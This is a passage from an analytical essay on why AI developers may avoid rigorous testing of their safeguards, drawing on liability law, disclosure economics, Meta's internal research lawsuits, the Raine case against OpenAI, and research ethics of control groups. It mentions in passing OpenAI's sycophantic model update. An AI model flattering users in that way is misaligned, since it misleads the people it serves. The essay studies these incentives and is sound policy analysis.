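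Campbell's remedy reduces *A*. If the leaders have agreed to support the team until it solves the problem, a failed first attempt does the team little harm, so it can risk testing whether the attempt worked. Timing also matters. If the result arrives after the company has released the model and moved its engineers to the next one, the chance of a successful replacement may be close to zero, and even an accurate test can embarrass the team without benefiting it.

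The formula also allows for an innocent reason not to test, which is that the team may have better uses for its time. If a team is 95% confident that its intervention works, the chance that a test will reveal a failure is only a sixth of what it is at 70%. Skipping the test is reasonable if that confidence rests on good earlier experiments, but much less so if it rests on a before-and-after comparison.

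### Doubted programs and the search for credibility

If these incentives matter in practice, trusted interventions will often go untested, while supporters of new interventions that people doubt will ask for trials. The best evidence comes from international development. *Learning to constrain* (Corduneanu-Huci, Dorsch and Maarek, 2017) quotes a practitioner who said that if you don't ask about results, "you don't fail, and your budget isn't cut". It also describes politicians who wanted trials because their programs were under attack.

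In India, the government was introducing biometric identity cards to reduce theft from social benefits. Critics feared surveillance and worried that old and disabled people would lose their payments. Some politicians championed a randomised trial that found a large reduction in losses. In Liberia, the government faced international criticism over a plan to hand its primary schools to a private company, and commissioned an outside trial. Some American welfare programs with doubtful reputations asked for trials for similar reasons.

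Corduneanu-Huci and colleagues also collected 289 development RCTs from 43 countries between 1995 and 2015. Governments that were more likely to lose power were also more likely to take part in trials. The pattern appeared only when the government was a partner in the trial, not when researchers worked with charities or universities. This fits the idea that insecure politicians seek tests, but Corduneanu-Huci and colleagues instead think that a government that expects to lose may test reforms that would limit its successor's power.

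A later study, *Policy Evaluation in Polarized Polities* (2023), is closer to the approval-threshold argument. It found that trials are more common in polarised countries, and attributes this to a "credibility premium", the extra trust a politician can gain from a rigorous test when opponents doubt everything the government says. Neither study is an experiment, so other differences between countries could explain the results, and both measured polarisation indirectly, through ethnic divisions.

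Corduneanu-Huci and colleagues noticed that politicians seemed happy to test campaign messages whatever their situation. Parties in the United States, Canada and Benin worked with researchers to find out which messages won votes. A party loses almost nothing when a message does badly, because it can drop the message without admitting that a policy failed. A software company is in much the same position when it A/B tests a button or a subscription offer. Frequent testing of that kind is weak evidence that a company would be willing to test a safeguard it has already praised in public.

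Passing a test may not win much support, either. In *Scaling Up and Evaluation* (2004), Duflo hoped that credible evaluations could build lasting support for aid. After the United States dismantled USAID, its foreign aid agency, Moss argued in *More evidence won't save development* (2026) that calls for more RCTs misunderstood the problem, because aid's political support had always been shallow. Some audiences are not open to persuasion. HuffPost's *Who Opposes Evidence-Based Reform?* quotes an American state school superintendent who told a room of researchers, "If research confirms what I believe, it is good research." Running a trial to persuade such an audience is not worthwhile, even if the program works.

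### Three interests inside a developer

An AI developer contains several groups with different stakes in a test. *It's All About MeE* (Pritchett, Samji and Hammer, 2012) describes a similar division in international development between organisations that run projects and organisations that fund them. Those that run projects try to do their best with the money they have and to attract more, so they often see evaluation as a threat. Funders have to choose among many projects and want to know which ones work.

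A safety team is in the same position as the organisation that runs the project. Its staff and computing budget depend partly on whether the company's leaders believe in its safeguards, though its members may also care more than anyone else whether those safeguards work. Much then depends on what the company rewards. Ruth Levine argued in Boston Review that aid institutions reward their staff for doing things rather than for building evidence. A developer would create the same incentive if it promoted engineers for getting safeguards into the next release but gave them no credit for discovering that an old one is useless.

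The product team bears many of the drawbacks of a safeguard, such as refused requests and slower replies. It gains if a test shows that an irritating filter does nothing and loses little if the filter works, so it has reason to ask for tests of the safeguards it dislikes most. It may also be content to measure only the drawbacks. The benchmark points that Fable lost because of its cybersecurity safeguards are the sort of figure a product team could take into a budget meeting. If the safety team has no comparable figure for the harm prevented, its safeguard may fall below the leaders' threshold, and the safety team will then want a test too.

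The company's leaders have mixed interests. They fund its teams, dividing money and computing power between them, so they should want to know what works. But they also advocate for the company's safeguards to regulators, customers and journalists, and may already have said that the safeguards are effective. A private test suits them well because they can learn from it without risking outside approval. The approval-threshold argument therefore gives leaders a stronger reason to keep tests private than to avoid them. Privacy reassures the safety team much less, because the leaders are the people the team needs to convince.

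Pritchett and colleagues suggest that the people who run a project would find testing less threatening if they tried several versions at once and compared them with each other. A safety team could randomly give users one of three crisis messages and keep the one that leads the most people to contact a helpline. No result would show that the team's work was worthless, and the team would learn something useful for its next design. But all three messages might do no good, and nobody would know without a group that received no message or the company's previous one.

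### When the developer pays for failure

One objection is that an AI developer, unlike a governor with a disappointing traffic program, may suffer directly when its safeguard fails. It can lose customers, face lawsuits or have to withdraw a product, so it should want to discover the failure before its users do.

This incentive is stronger when the developer expects to bear less of the harm. Suppose a faulty safeguard would cause $100 million of harm, a replacement would have a 50% chance of preventing all of it, and a failed test would cost the company $8 million in lost confidence. If the safeguard is faulty, finding out prevents $50 million of harm on average, so society would want the test. A company that expects to pay for a tenth of the harm would save only $5 million on average, so it would rather not run the test. Even if running the test were free, the company would want it only if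 it expected to bear more than 16% of the harm.

The objection is therefore strongest when a failure is quick, visible and easy to trace to the developer. A business that loses private emails to a prompt injection will probably notice and may switch to another provider, so the developer has good reason to find out whether its defences work. OpenAI's sycophantic update was also easy to notice. But if a teenager slowly becomes more isolated over a year of chatbot use, the family may never know whether the chatbot contributed. In the most severe cases, such as a pandemic that began with an AI model's advice, the damage could be far greater than any company could pay for, and shareholders can't lose more than they have invested.

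The published tests fit this pattern fairly well, with better evidence on prompt-injection probes than on protections for distressed users. But probes are also much easier to test, so the pattern can't show which explanation matters more. Even a developer that expects to bear the consequences of a failure may hesitate to look for one if it has no replacement ready, because a private test that finds a fault could later be evidence that the company knew about the harm and carried on.

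## How a bad result can be used against the organisation

If a developer tests a safeguard privately, the result may not stay private. During *discovery*, the pretrial stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including internal studies, slides and staff messages. Employees can also leak these documents. A disappointing test result may therefore reach a jury years later, after someone has been harmed.

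A bad result can help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the harm. It can also show that the company foresaw the harm, which matters in *negligence* cases, where a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the company's public statements were more favourable than the result, the result can support a claim that it misled the public. In many American states, a jury can also award punitive damages against a company that knew of a danger and disregarded it.

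Even a good result carries some risk. If a trial shows that a reminder to take a break reduces late-night use among teenagers, a plaintiff can ask why the company did not switch it on for all of them. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a former Meta data scientist told a jury in Oakland, California, in August 2026 that the company, because of its core business metrics, had rejected a proposal to make Instagram's break reminder the default. That decision would have been easier to defend if Meta had never learned how few teenagers used the opt-in version.

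### Makers of toxic products

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (1997) argued that American liability law penalises companies for studying the long-term safety of their products. At the time, more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. A person who developed cancer decades after exposure had to show that the product more likely than not caused it, and every court wanted some scientific research showing that the product could cause that kind of injury.

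Usually only the manufacturer could do that research. It knew what was in the product and who was exposed to it, and it could often keep the ingredients secret. Government programs had run animal cancer studies on only 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated. A manufacturer that did no research could therefore expect most claims to fail for lack of evidence, which Wagner called "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer that looked for a hazard and found one faced a "penalty for knowledge", because it had supplied the missing evidence itself.

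Some states let manufacturers defend themselves by showing that they had done state-of-the-art research and could not have found the hazard. Wagner thought this defence too unreliable to encourage much testing. Other states did not recognise it, and plaintiffs could usually choose where to sue. A manufacturer whose testing fell slightly short of the standard lost the defence, and the plaintiff could still use the unfavourable results.

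In a 1992 model, the economist Steven Shavell concluded that *strict liability* gives a company reason to investigate a risk whenever the information is worth the cost, because the company must pay for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Wagner objected that Shavell had assumed victims could find the evidence elsewhere.

That assumption matters in the earlier example of the faulty safeguard, which causes $100 million of harm and has a replacement with a 50% chance of preventing all of it. If victims can always prove their case, finding the fault cuts what the company expects to pay from $100 million to $50 million. But suppose victims have a 10% chance of proving their case without the company's test and a 60% chance with it. The company then expects to pay $10 million if it never tests and $30 million if it finds the fault and installs the replacement, even though doing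 so halves the expected harm. With a replacement this likely to work, testing saves the company money only if it less than doubles the victims' chance of proving their case.

Wagner limited the argument to harms that appear slowly and have many possible causes, since victims can prove an immediate injury more easily. Chatbots can cause both kinds. A dangerous reply stays in the user's chat history, and an outside expert may be able to send the same request to the same model, so a developer gains little legal protection by not testing for such replies. An outsider would find it much harder to show that a year of chatbot use made teenagers lonelier, because that takes a large controlled study, and the developer is best placed to run one. The legal incentive to avoid testing is therefore strongest for trials with live users, which are also the hardest tests to run and the ones developers publish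 least.

A trial's result might still not win an individual's case. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 teenagers who don't use a chatbot develop a serious problem and 15 in 100,000 who do use it develop the problem, and a trial shows that the chatbot accounts for the difference. The chatbot then causes a third of the cases among its users, so a family couldn't show from those numbers alone that it was more likely than not the cause of their child's problem. A state suing the company for misleading the public may not have to tie the harm to one teenager, so the same trial could be much more useful to an attorney general.

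### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

One remedy is to require companies to publish what they find. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compared this rule with one that lets companies stay silent. If companies already have the information, a duty to disclose is better for consumers. But companies gather more information when they can keep bad news to themselves.

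Suppose a business customer will pay $10 million for a chatbot if the customer knows nothing about its safeguards, $14 million if a test shows that they work well, and $6 million if it shows that they work badly. The two results are equally likely, and the test costs $1 million. If the developer doesn't disclose a result, the customer still pays $10 million.

| Rule | After a good result | After a bad result | Average, less the cost of the test | Without a test |
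|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company may stay silent | $14 million | $10 million | $11 million | $10 million |
| Company must publish | $14 million | $6 million | $9 million | $10 million |

If a company will test its product only when it may keep the results private, a duty to publish leaves customers with no results, and the company never finds out that it has something to fix. For this reason, Polinsky and Shavell concluded that voluntary disclosure could be better for society. They found the same trade-off when companies are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect, because customers who expect full compensation have no reason to pay less for a riskier product.

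A duty to test removes the problem because a company can no longer avoid bad news by not testing. Wagner's later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), proposed liability rules that would make corporations rigorously investigate the widespread harms they may be causing and disclose what they already know. The rules would also have to define what counts as a test. Otherwise a developer could meet its obligation with an easy test and publish the reassuring result.

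### When silence gives a company away

Customers may assume that a company that doesn't publish its test results has bad ones. Suppose three companies sell safeguards that prevent 80%, 50% and 20% of harmful replies. Customers know these figures but not which company each belongs to. They also know that each company has run an accurate test, and that it can publish the result for free but cannot fake it. If nobody publishes, customers assume each safeguard prevents the average, 50%, so the best company gains by publishing. The remaining two safeguards average 35%, so the middle company gains by publishing too. Customers can then infer that the last company's safeguard prevents only 20%. Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it suggests that companies will disclose even bad results without a law requiring it.

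The argument fails when customers can't tell whether a company has run a test. Imagine a large market with a third of the companies at 80%, a third at 50% and a third at 20%, where only some have tested and those are no better or worse than the rest. A tested company at 80% or 50% still gains by publishing. A tested company at 20% can stay silent, because customers can't distinguish it from the companies that have nothing to publish.

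| Share of companies that have tested | Share of harmful replies that customers expect a silent company's safeguard to prevent |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 90% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 42.5% |
| 10% | 48.9% |

When half the companies have tested, those with the worst results more than double their apparent effectiveness by withholding them. When only a tenth have tested, customers rate a company that reports nothing almost as highly as the average one. Bad results are easiest to hide where testing seems rare, and randomised trials of protections for chatbot users do seem rare. Drug companies benefited from similar uncertainty about which trials had been run when they left disappointing ones unpublished. Outsiders would only need to know that a company had run a test for unravelling to start again, because they could then draw their own conclusions from a missing result.

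### Project Mercury

In November 2025, lawyers for American school districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat filed a brief that quoted internal Meta documents. Carrier Management describes the allegations in detail. In a 2020 project code-named Mercury, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. According to the documents, people who stopped using it for a week reported that they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less.

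The brief alleges that Meta then stopped further work, did not publish the findings, and dismissed them internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One staff researcher allegedly disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another allegedly worried that keeping quiet would look like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about the harm of cigarettes. The brief also alleges that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. This is the plaintiffs' account, and they chose the quotations from documents that were not public at the time.

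Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a different reason for stopping, which Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025) quotes. He said the study was a pilot for a larger project, meant to test whether its designers' efforts could overcome *expectation effects*, which arise when people feel better because they expect to. He said those efforts failed. In his view, the result showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

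The methodological problem is real, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, even if they were randomly assigned to quit. Their improvement could come partly or entirely from what they expected. A drug trial can reduce this problem by giving the control group an identical-looking pill.

That is a good reason to abandon a particular design, but a weak one for not studying the question at all. Meta could have randomly changed something that users were unlikely to notice, such as how often Facebook sent them notifications, and then surveyed their mood. It could also have asked participants beforehand whether they expected to feel better, and checked whether those who didn't also improved. Expectation effects would probably have made Facebook look worse than it was, so Meta could have cited a finding of no change as reassuring evidence. The quotations and Stone's reply don't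 show whether Meta would have found the same flaw in a study that cleared Facebook, which would help in judging its motive.

Unlike Project Mercury, which measured the harm from a product, a safety trial would measure the benefit of a protection. The same brief also alleges that Meta blocked tests of safety features that it feared would hurt growth, and that it deliberately designed features for young users that were ineffective and rarely used. Stone disputed this and called the company's safety work "broadly effective". A published trial of those features would support that claim much better than a spokesman's word.

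### Verdicts, settlements and lawyers' advice

Cases over social media and young people's mental health began to reach juries in 2026. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). That month a New Mexico jury also sided with the state, which had accused Meta of knowingly damaging children's mental health and hiding what it had learned about the sexual exploitation of children on its services. The penalty was $375 million, and in August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

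Later in August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with nearly every state, and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. By the end of October it had also settled with the first school district chosen for trial and with both teenagers in the second Los Angeles case. Claims Journal expected that case to go ahead against Snap alone. The settlements ended these claims against Meta without a jury deciding whether the claims were true. A $25 billion penalty against Meta in New Mexico that October concerned privacy and hate speech, and Meta said it would appeal.

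Internal research seems to have hurt Meta in the two March trials. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports the view of Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both, that damning internal findings seemed to contradict the company's public image. If he is right, Meta could have reduced its legal risk either by doing less research or by making more modest public claims. The school districts' brief also made more detailed allegations against Meta than against the other platforms. Meta had hired social scientists to study its users more than a decade earlier, and having more research for plaintiffs to quote may have hurt it. But YouTube also lost in Los Angeles, so having less research doesn't reliably protect a company.

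Some evidence suggests that leaks and lawsuits have led Meta to restrict its research. Vanian reports that Meta began clamping down on its research teams after an employee, Frances Haugen, became a prominent whistleblower. In August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't release its user research, because a famous leak had shown that people would misinterpret and misrepresent it (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). Meta could stop publishing research for this reason and still run studies.

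The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, from October 2025, provides stronger evidence that legal risk can change the research itself. Judge Yvonne Williams reviewed four internal documents from 2022 and 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits. In two of them, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators could use them. Another described lawyers trying to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk from lawsuits. Meta did not dispute that the messages were genuine.

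Legal advice is normally confidential, but an exception applies when a client uses it to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Williams found probable cause to apply the exception and ordered Meta to hand over the documents, but stressed that the court was not deciding whether Meta had committed any such misconduct. Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", Engadget reported in *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

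Other judges have been more cautious about the exception. In January 2026 a federal judge in California held that it did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July the D.C. Court of Appeals let Williams's order stand, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta's challenge, notes that the court held only that the order was not a "clear and indisputable error". Whether or not plaintiffs may use the messages, they are good evidence that fear of liability affected some of Meta's research, though four documents can't show how much.

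Companies can also become careful about what they write down. The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* in the D.C. case cites a guide for corporate lawyers on avoiding the "Internal Document from Hell". Some of that advice may be harmless, since a careless joke about a study can mislead a jury. But if researchers avoid writing that a protection doesn't work, the engineers who need to replace it may never find out.

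### Chatbots in court

AI developers may have less legal protection than social networks. Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, shields online platforms from suits over what their users post. Olson (2026) reports in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* that, according to legal experts, the law doesn't cover AI because models create their own content. Developers could therefore face ordinary negligence and product defect claims. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* draws a similar conclusion from the social media verdicts and warns company lawyers that every internal debate over a feature meant to increase engagement is now potential evidence.

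A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how plaintiffs can use a developer's own safety records against it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm while ChatGPT continued the conversations, and that the company rushed safety testing of GPT-4o. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

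The flags and referrals are what Gueron called outcomes rather than impacts, so counting them doesn't show what difference the protection made. OpenAI could answer the parents much more persuasively if it had a trial showing that its referrals led more people to contact a helpline. But if the trial had shown no effect and OpenAI had kept the same referrals, the parents would have the stronger argument. A company that is unsure of its referrals may therefore see a trial as a legal risk, even though a trial is the best way to find out whether to change them.

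It is too early to say whether having tested a safeguard will help AI developers in court. Olson expects records of internal warnings, testing and product decisions to influence what judges and juries find. Those records could help a developer that acted on its results and hurt one that ignored them. Olson also points out that large penalties take years to arrive, so a product can succeed long before a court decides whether its safeguards were adequate. A company in a hurry to release its next model may therefore give little weight to a future verdict, whether it would be penalised for testing or for not testing.

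According to Vanian, OpenAI and Anthropic invested heavily in researchers to study how AI affects users and publish their findings, and must now decide whether to keep funding that work or suppress it. The threat of litigation has not stopped all publication. OpenAI published its estimates of undesirable replies in sensitive conversations two months after the Raine family sued, but it could also report the good news that the model had improved.

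### The legal risk of not testing

A company can also be negligent for avoiding tests. Under American law, liability often depends on what a manufacturer should have known, as well as what it knew. Wagner cites two California appeals decisions in which the courts expected manufacturers to investigate. In a 1983 case against A.H. Robins, the maker of a contraceptive device, the court counted long-term animal studies as part of state-of-the-art testing. In a 1985 case against Johnson & Johnson, another panel expected follow-up studies after consumers complained of toxic shock syndrome from tampons.

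The tampon case is the closer parallel for a chatbot developer, which receives complaints from users and often has records of the conversations. Once families have reported similar harms, the developer will struggle to argue that it had no reason to investigate. Its lawyers could reasonably recommend a controlled trial as evidence of care, especially if the company has already decided to act on the result.

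Even with a duty to investigate, a developer can still benefit from ignorance, as Wagner described, because a plaintiff has to prove that the product caused the injury. A developer that has never run a trial may have been careless and still win for lack of evidence. A developer is in the worst position if it ran a small study, found signs of harm and stopped investigating, because the plaintiff then has some evidence of cause and can also argue that the developer should have found out more.

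## Why withholding a protection from a control group looks wrong

A developer may refuse to run a trial because it thinks the trial would be wrong, even if it fears neither an embarrassing result nor a lawsuit. Suppose it has built a safeguard that recognises suicidal users and steers them towards help. The developer thinks the safeguard probably works and could switch it on for everyone immediately. To measure the effect on people's lives, it would have to leave the safeguard off for some users, knowing that a few of them may be in danger, that some may be children and that none of them agreed to take part. A social program with too few places can defend a lottery as the fairest way to fill them, but a developer rarely has that defence, because copying software costs almost nothing.

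Suppose a million people will discuss self-harm with the chatbot over the next six months, and the developer thinks its safeguard has a 70% chance of working. If it works, it prevents serious harm to one in 1,000 of these people, and if it doesn't, it does nothing. Withholding it from a random 1% leaves 10,000 people without it, and on average seven of them come to serious harm that it would have prevented. But without a trial, there is a 30% chance that the developer keeps relying on a useless safeguard. If an accurate trial would reveal this, and a replacement has a 50% chance of preventing as much harm as the original would have if it worked, the trial spares an average of 150 people serious harm in every later six-month period.

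The trial is clearly the better choice on those numbers, as long as it gives the right answer and the developer acts on it. Someone can accept the arithmetic and still object, because the seven people who come to harm get nothing in return and nobody asked for their consent.

### Equipoise

Medicine has a similar problem. Doctors owe each patient the best care they can give, so assigning treatments at random seems wrong. The usual answer is that random assignment is acceptable under *equipoise*, which means real uncertainty about which treatment is better. If nobody knows, a patient in either group gets care that may well be the best available.

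When Freedman (1987) wrote *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, researchers understood equipoise to mean that the doctor running a trial must have no preference between the treatments from beginning to end. Freedman thought this made trials almost impossible to start or finish, because most doctors have a hunch, and early results will create a preference long before they prove anything. Freedman instead proposed *clinical equipoise*, under which a trial is ethical while the profession's expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better, even if each of them has a firm opinion.

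In a BMJ debate thirty years later, Rid and Miller said the equipoise requirement had been a mistake from the start, while Hey, London and colleagues argued that patients would be asked to make greater sacrifices for science under the alternatives. A chatbot company isn't its users' doctor, so it may not owe each of them the best possible care. But it does owe them something, especially if it has told them or their parents that the product protects them.

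By Freedman's standard, the safety team's 70% confidence doesn't rule out a trial. Disagreement among informed people outside the team, such as clinicians who treat suicidal teenagers, matters more, and they could often disagree. A crisis message might lead someone to call a helpline, or it might feel dismissive and send them to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. If the other 30% in the example were the chance that the safeguard backfires just as strongly, withholding it would harm four people on average rather than seven, and at even odds it would harm none on average.

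Equipoise is harder to claim for some other protections. Anthropic's system prompt greatly improved Claude's behavior in simulated self-harm conversations. That doesn't prove that it helps real users, but few experts would want to remove it from conversations with distressed people to find out. A company that has advertised a safeguard as effective also can't easily claim to be unsure whether it works when it wants a control group.

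### Asking people first

A developer could address the complaint that users never consented by inviting them to join a safety trial when they sign up and randomly assigning only those who agree. But volunteers may differ from other users, and the people most at risk may be the least likely to volunteer. Asking users during a crisis would be worse, because the question itself could affect what they do next.

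Strict consent rules can prevent useful trials. Gopinathan, Elgersma and colleagues surveyed Norwegian government agencies for *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* (2025) and found that the national public health institute had dropped several planned trials of infection control because getting everyone's consent was impractical. Norway's health ministry has since proposed exempting research from the consent requirement when the risk is minimal, getting consent from enough people isn't feasible, and the expected benefits to society are significant. A trial of break reminders might meet all three conditions, but a trial that switched off a suicide safeguard would probably carry more than minimal risk.

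*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media users in A/B tests don't give consent and rarely know about the test. For sensitive topics, it recommends getting consent or, where advance notice would spoil the experiment, telling participants afterwards.

### Do people dislike experiments?

Even a trial that gives everyone a protection may offend people. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants in nine domains, from hospital safety to self-driving cars. In the first study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. Some read that the director printed the precautions on doctors' badges, others that the director put up posters,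 and the rest that the director randomly assigned patients to one method or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

In the four studies where researchers sorted participants' comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either. Another 24% of those who read about an experiment objected to experimenting on people at all, with remarks about "guinea pigs" or "playing with lives". Healthcare staff disliked the experiments about as much as the public did.

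Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that the comparison was misleading. An experiment might randomly give people either a dessert with dairy or one with peanuts. If 30% can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert alone is a problem for 30% of people, but the experiment is a problem for 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. A better test is whether people rate an experiment below whichever of its two policies they like less. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this by pairing ratings from different people. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policies.

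Three researchers thought the other two scenarios were flawed. In one, the hospital director seems to withhold a life-saving reminder for no good reason, but only in the version with the experiment. The same researchers had also run six studies, reported in *Critical Condition*. When participants found every policy in a corporate experiment acceptable, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent.

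In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues then applied the critics' own test by asking each of 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. But opinion was split, with 44% ranking the experiment worst of the three options and 37% ranking it best.

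Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reported seven more studies with 5,200 participants, run with Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis. The aversion appeared when they repeated an original study exactly, but did not reliably appear in six studies with different wording, recruitment platforms and countries. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the exact repetition had succeeded and that the other six studies changed too many things at once to show which of them mattered. Participants in those six also had to rate several hospitals on six measures each, and may have stopped paying attention.

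Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (2024). Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both of the policies it compared, and only 6% to 35% rated it above both. The public's aversion largely disappeared for trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because nobody could assume experts already knew which was best. *Reply to Vogt et al* (2024), by Mažar's team, answers a separate letter from Vogt's team and disputes what it means for a finding to generalise. Together, the studies suggest that many people dislike some experiments, but that the number depends heavily on the subject and the wording.

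People who disapprove of an experiment may choose it anyway. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) uses a German program that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. To encourage households, the program could send a letter about what they stood to lose, put a reminder inside the refrigerator, or run an experiment that randomly assigned one or the other.

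| Question | Share choosing the experiment |
|---|---|
| Which option is morally most appropriate? (public) | 39% |
| Which would you choose if it were up to you? (public) | 61% |
| Real choice that could decide what 200 households got (public) | 72% |
| Same real choice (policymakers and welfare practitioners) | 67% |

These results are encouraging, but only 75 policymakers and practitioners took part, and those making the real choice could later earn money by predicting which method worked better. The stakes for the households were also low. When Chlond and colleagues asked about genetic testing, which is more morally charged, only 8% of participants thought an experiment was the most appropriate option.

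Cardon and Lopoo (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial Aversion among Public Sector Leadership*, surveyed 2,050 leaders of government bodies and nonprofits and 2,060 other people. When asked to pick a way to evaluate a program, most did not choose a randomised trial. The leaders were about 13% more likely to choose one than the others, but the difference was smaller for more intensive programs, possibly because the control group would seem to be missing out on more. If AI developers think the same way, they will be most reluctant to run trials of their most serious protections.

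Both sides of the dispute give a developer reason to expect anger if it leaves a control group with no suicide safeguard. If people judge an experiment by its worst option, many will find this one unacceptable because one group has no safeguard. If the trial instead compared two reasonable safeguards, Dietvorst's team would expect the public to accept it, but Meyer's team would expect many people to object.

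### Facebook's emotion experiment

Technology companies have seen how badly the public can react. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of about 700,000 users without asking or telling them. It showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones to test whether emotions spread between friends. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negative ones. When the researchers published the results in 2014, users, journalists, ethicists and lawmakers condemned the experiment. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* connects such reactions to Meyer's findings.

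Facebook's software was already choosing which posts everyone saw, with unknown effects on their moods. If the company had made the same change for every user without measuring anything, few people would have noticed. Dietvorst and colleagues think people objected to what famous corporate experiments did to users, such as when OkCupid misled people about how well they matched a potential date. If they are right, companies should avoid testing objectionable things. But the outcry against Facebook followed publication, about two years after the experiment, so a company could also conclude that it is safer to experiment quietly or not at all. Meyer and colleagues warned that policymakers who expect objections may respond in those ways. There is no direct evidence that AI developers have done so.

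Giving up an experiment can leave everyone worse off. Critics faulted the education company Pearson for randomly assigning schools to versions of its software with or without encouraging messages. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had given the messages to everyone, probably nobody would have complained, and all the students would have had the worse version. In a 2019 lecture, Meyer argued that organisations such as hospitals, schools and businesses are often ethically obliged to experiment, because they already decide what the people who depend on them get.

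### Designs that leave nobody unprotected

The ethical objection can't explain every missing test. Nobody loses protection when a developer switches off a filter on a private copy of its model, and little is at stake if some adults don't see a reminder to take a break. The objection is serious for live trials of protections against grave harm, but developers can design those trials in ways that address much of it.

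A trial could compare two plausible safeguards, such as a crisis message and an automatic switch to a more cautious model. Every user gets one of them, and neither group is obviously worse off. The trial can show which safeguard works better, but not whether either is better than nothing. It also needs many more users than a trial with an unprotected control group. If one safeguard prevents 20% of harm and the other 15%, the trial has to detect a difference of five percentage points rather than 20, which takes roughly 16 times as many people.

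Another option is to leave all existing safeguards in place and add a new one for a random half of users. Gopinathan and colleagues report that Norwegian law requires something similar in trials of welfare benefits, where control groups can't receive less than they are entitled to. This design measures only what the new safeguard adds. Suppose an existing filter stops 80% of harmful replies and a new one would stop 50% by itself. If the two work independently, the new filter stops half of the remaining 20%, or 10% of the original total. If it catches only replies that the old filter already catches, it adds nothing, and the trial won't show that it would be useful by itself. The trial also doesn't show whether the old filter is worth keeping.

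With a *staggered introduction*, everyone gets the safeguard eventually, but chance decides who gets it first. Norway used this design when its state-owned alcohol retailer extended its Saturday opening hours. The retailer worried that customers in the areas that had to wait would be unhappy. After several meetings with the researchers, it agreed to extend the hours in three phases, taking the districts in random order and leaving out the major cities. Software companies often release new features gradually already to catch faults, so randomizing the order need not make anyone wait longer.

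The comparison ends when the last group gets the safeguard. A rollout over eight weeks can show whether more people open a link to a helpline, but not whether teenagers are less lonely a year later. Outside pressure can also end the comparison early. Gopinathan and colleagues describe a Norwegian trial of extra teachers that was supposed to follow pupils through four grades. The government introduced a new staffing rule for all schools before the trial finished, so the researchers had to limit their conclusions to the first two grades. A developer could easily cut its own comparison short by releasing the safeguard to everyone after an alarming news story.

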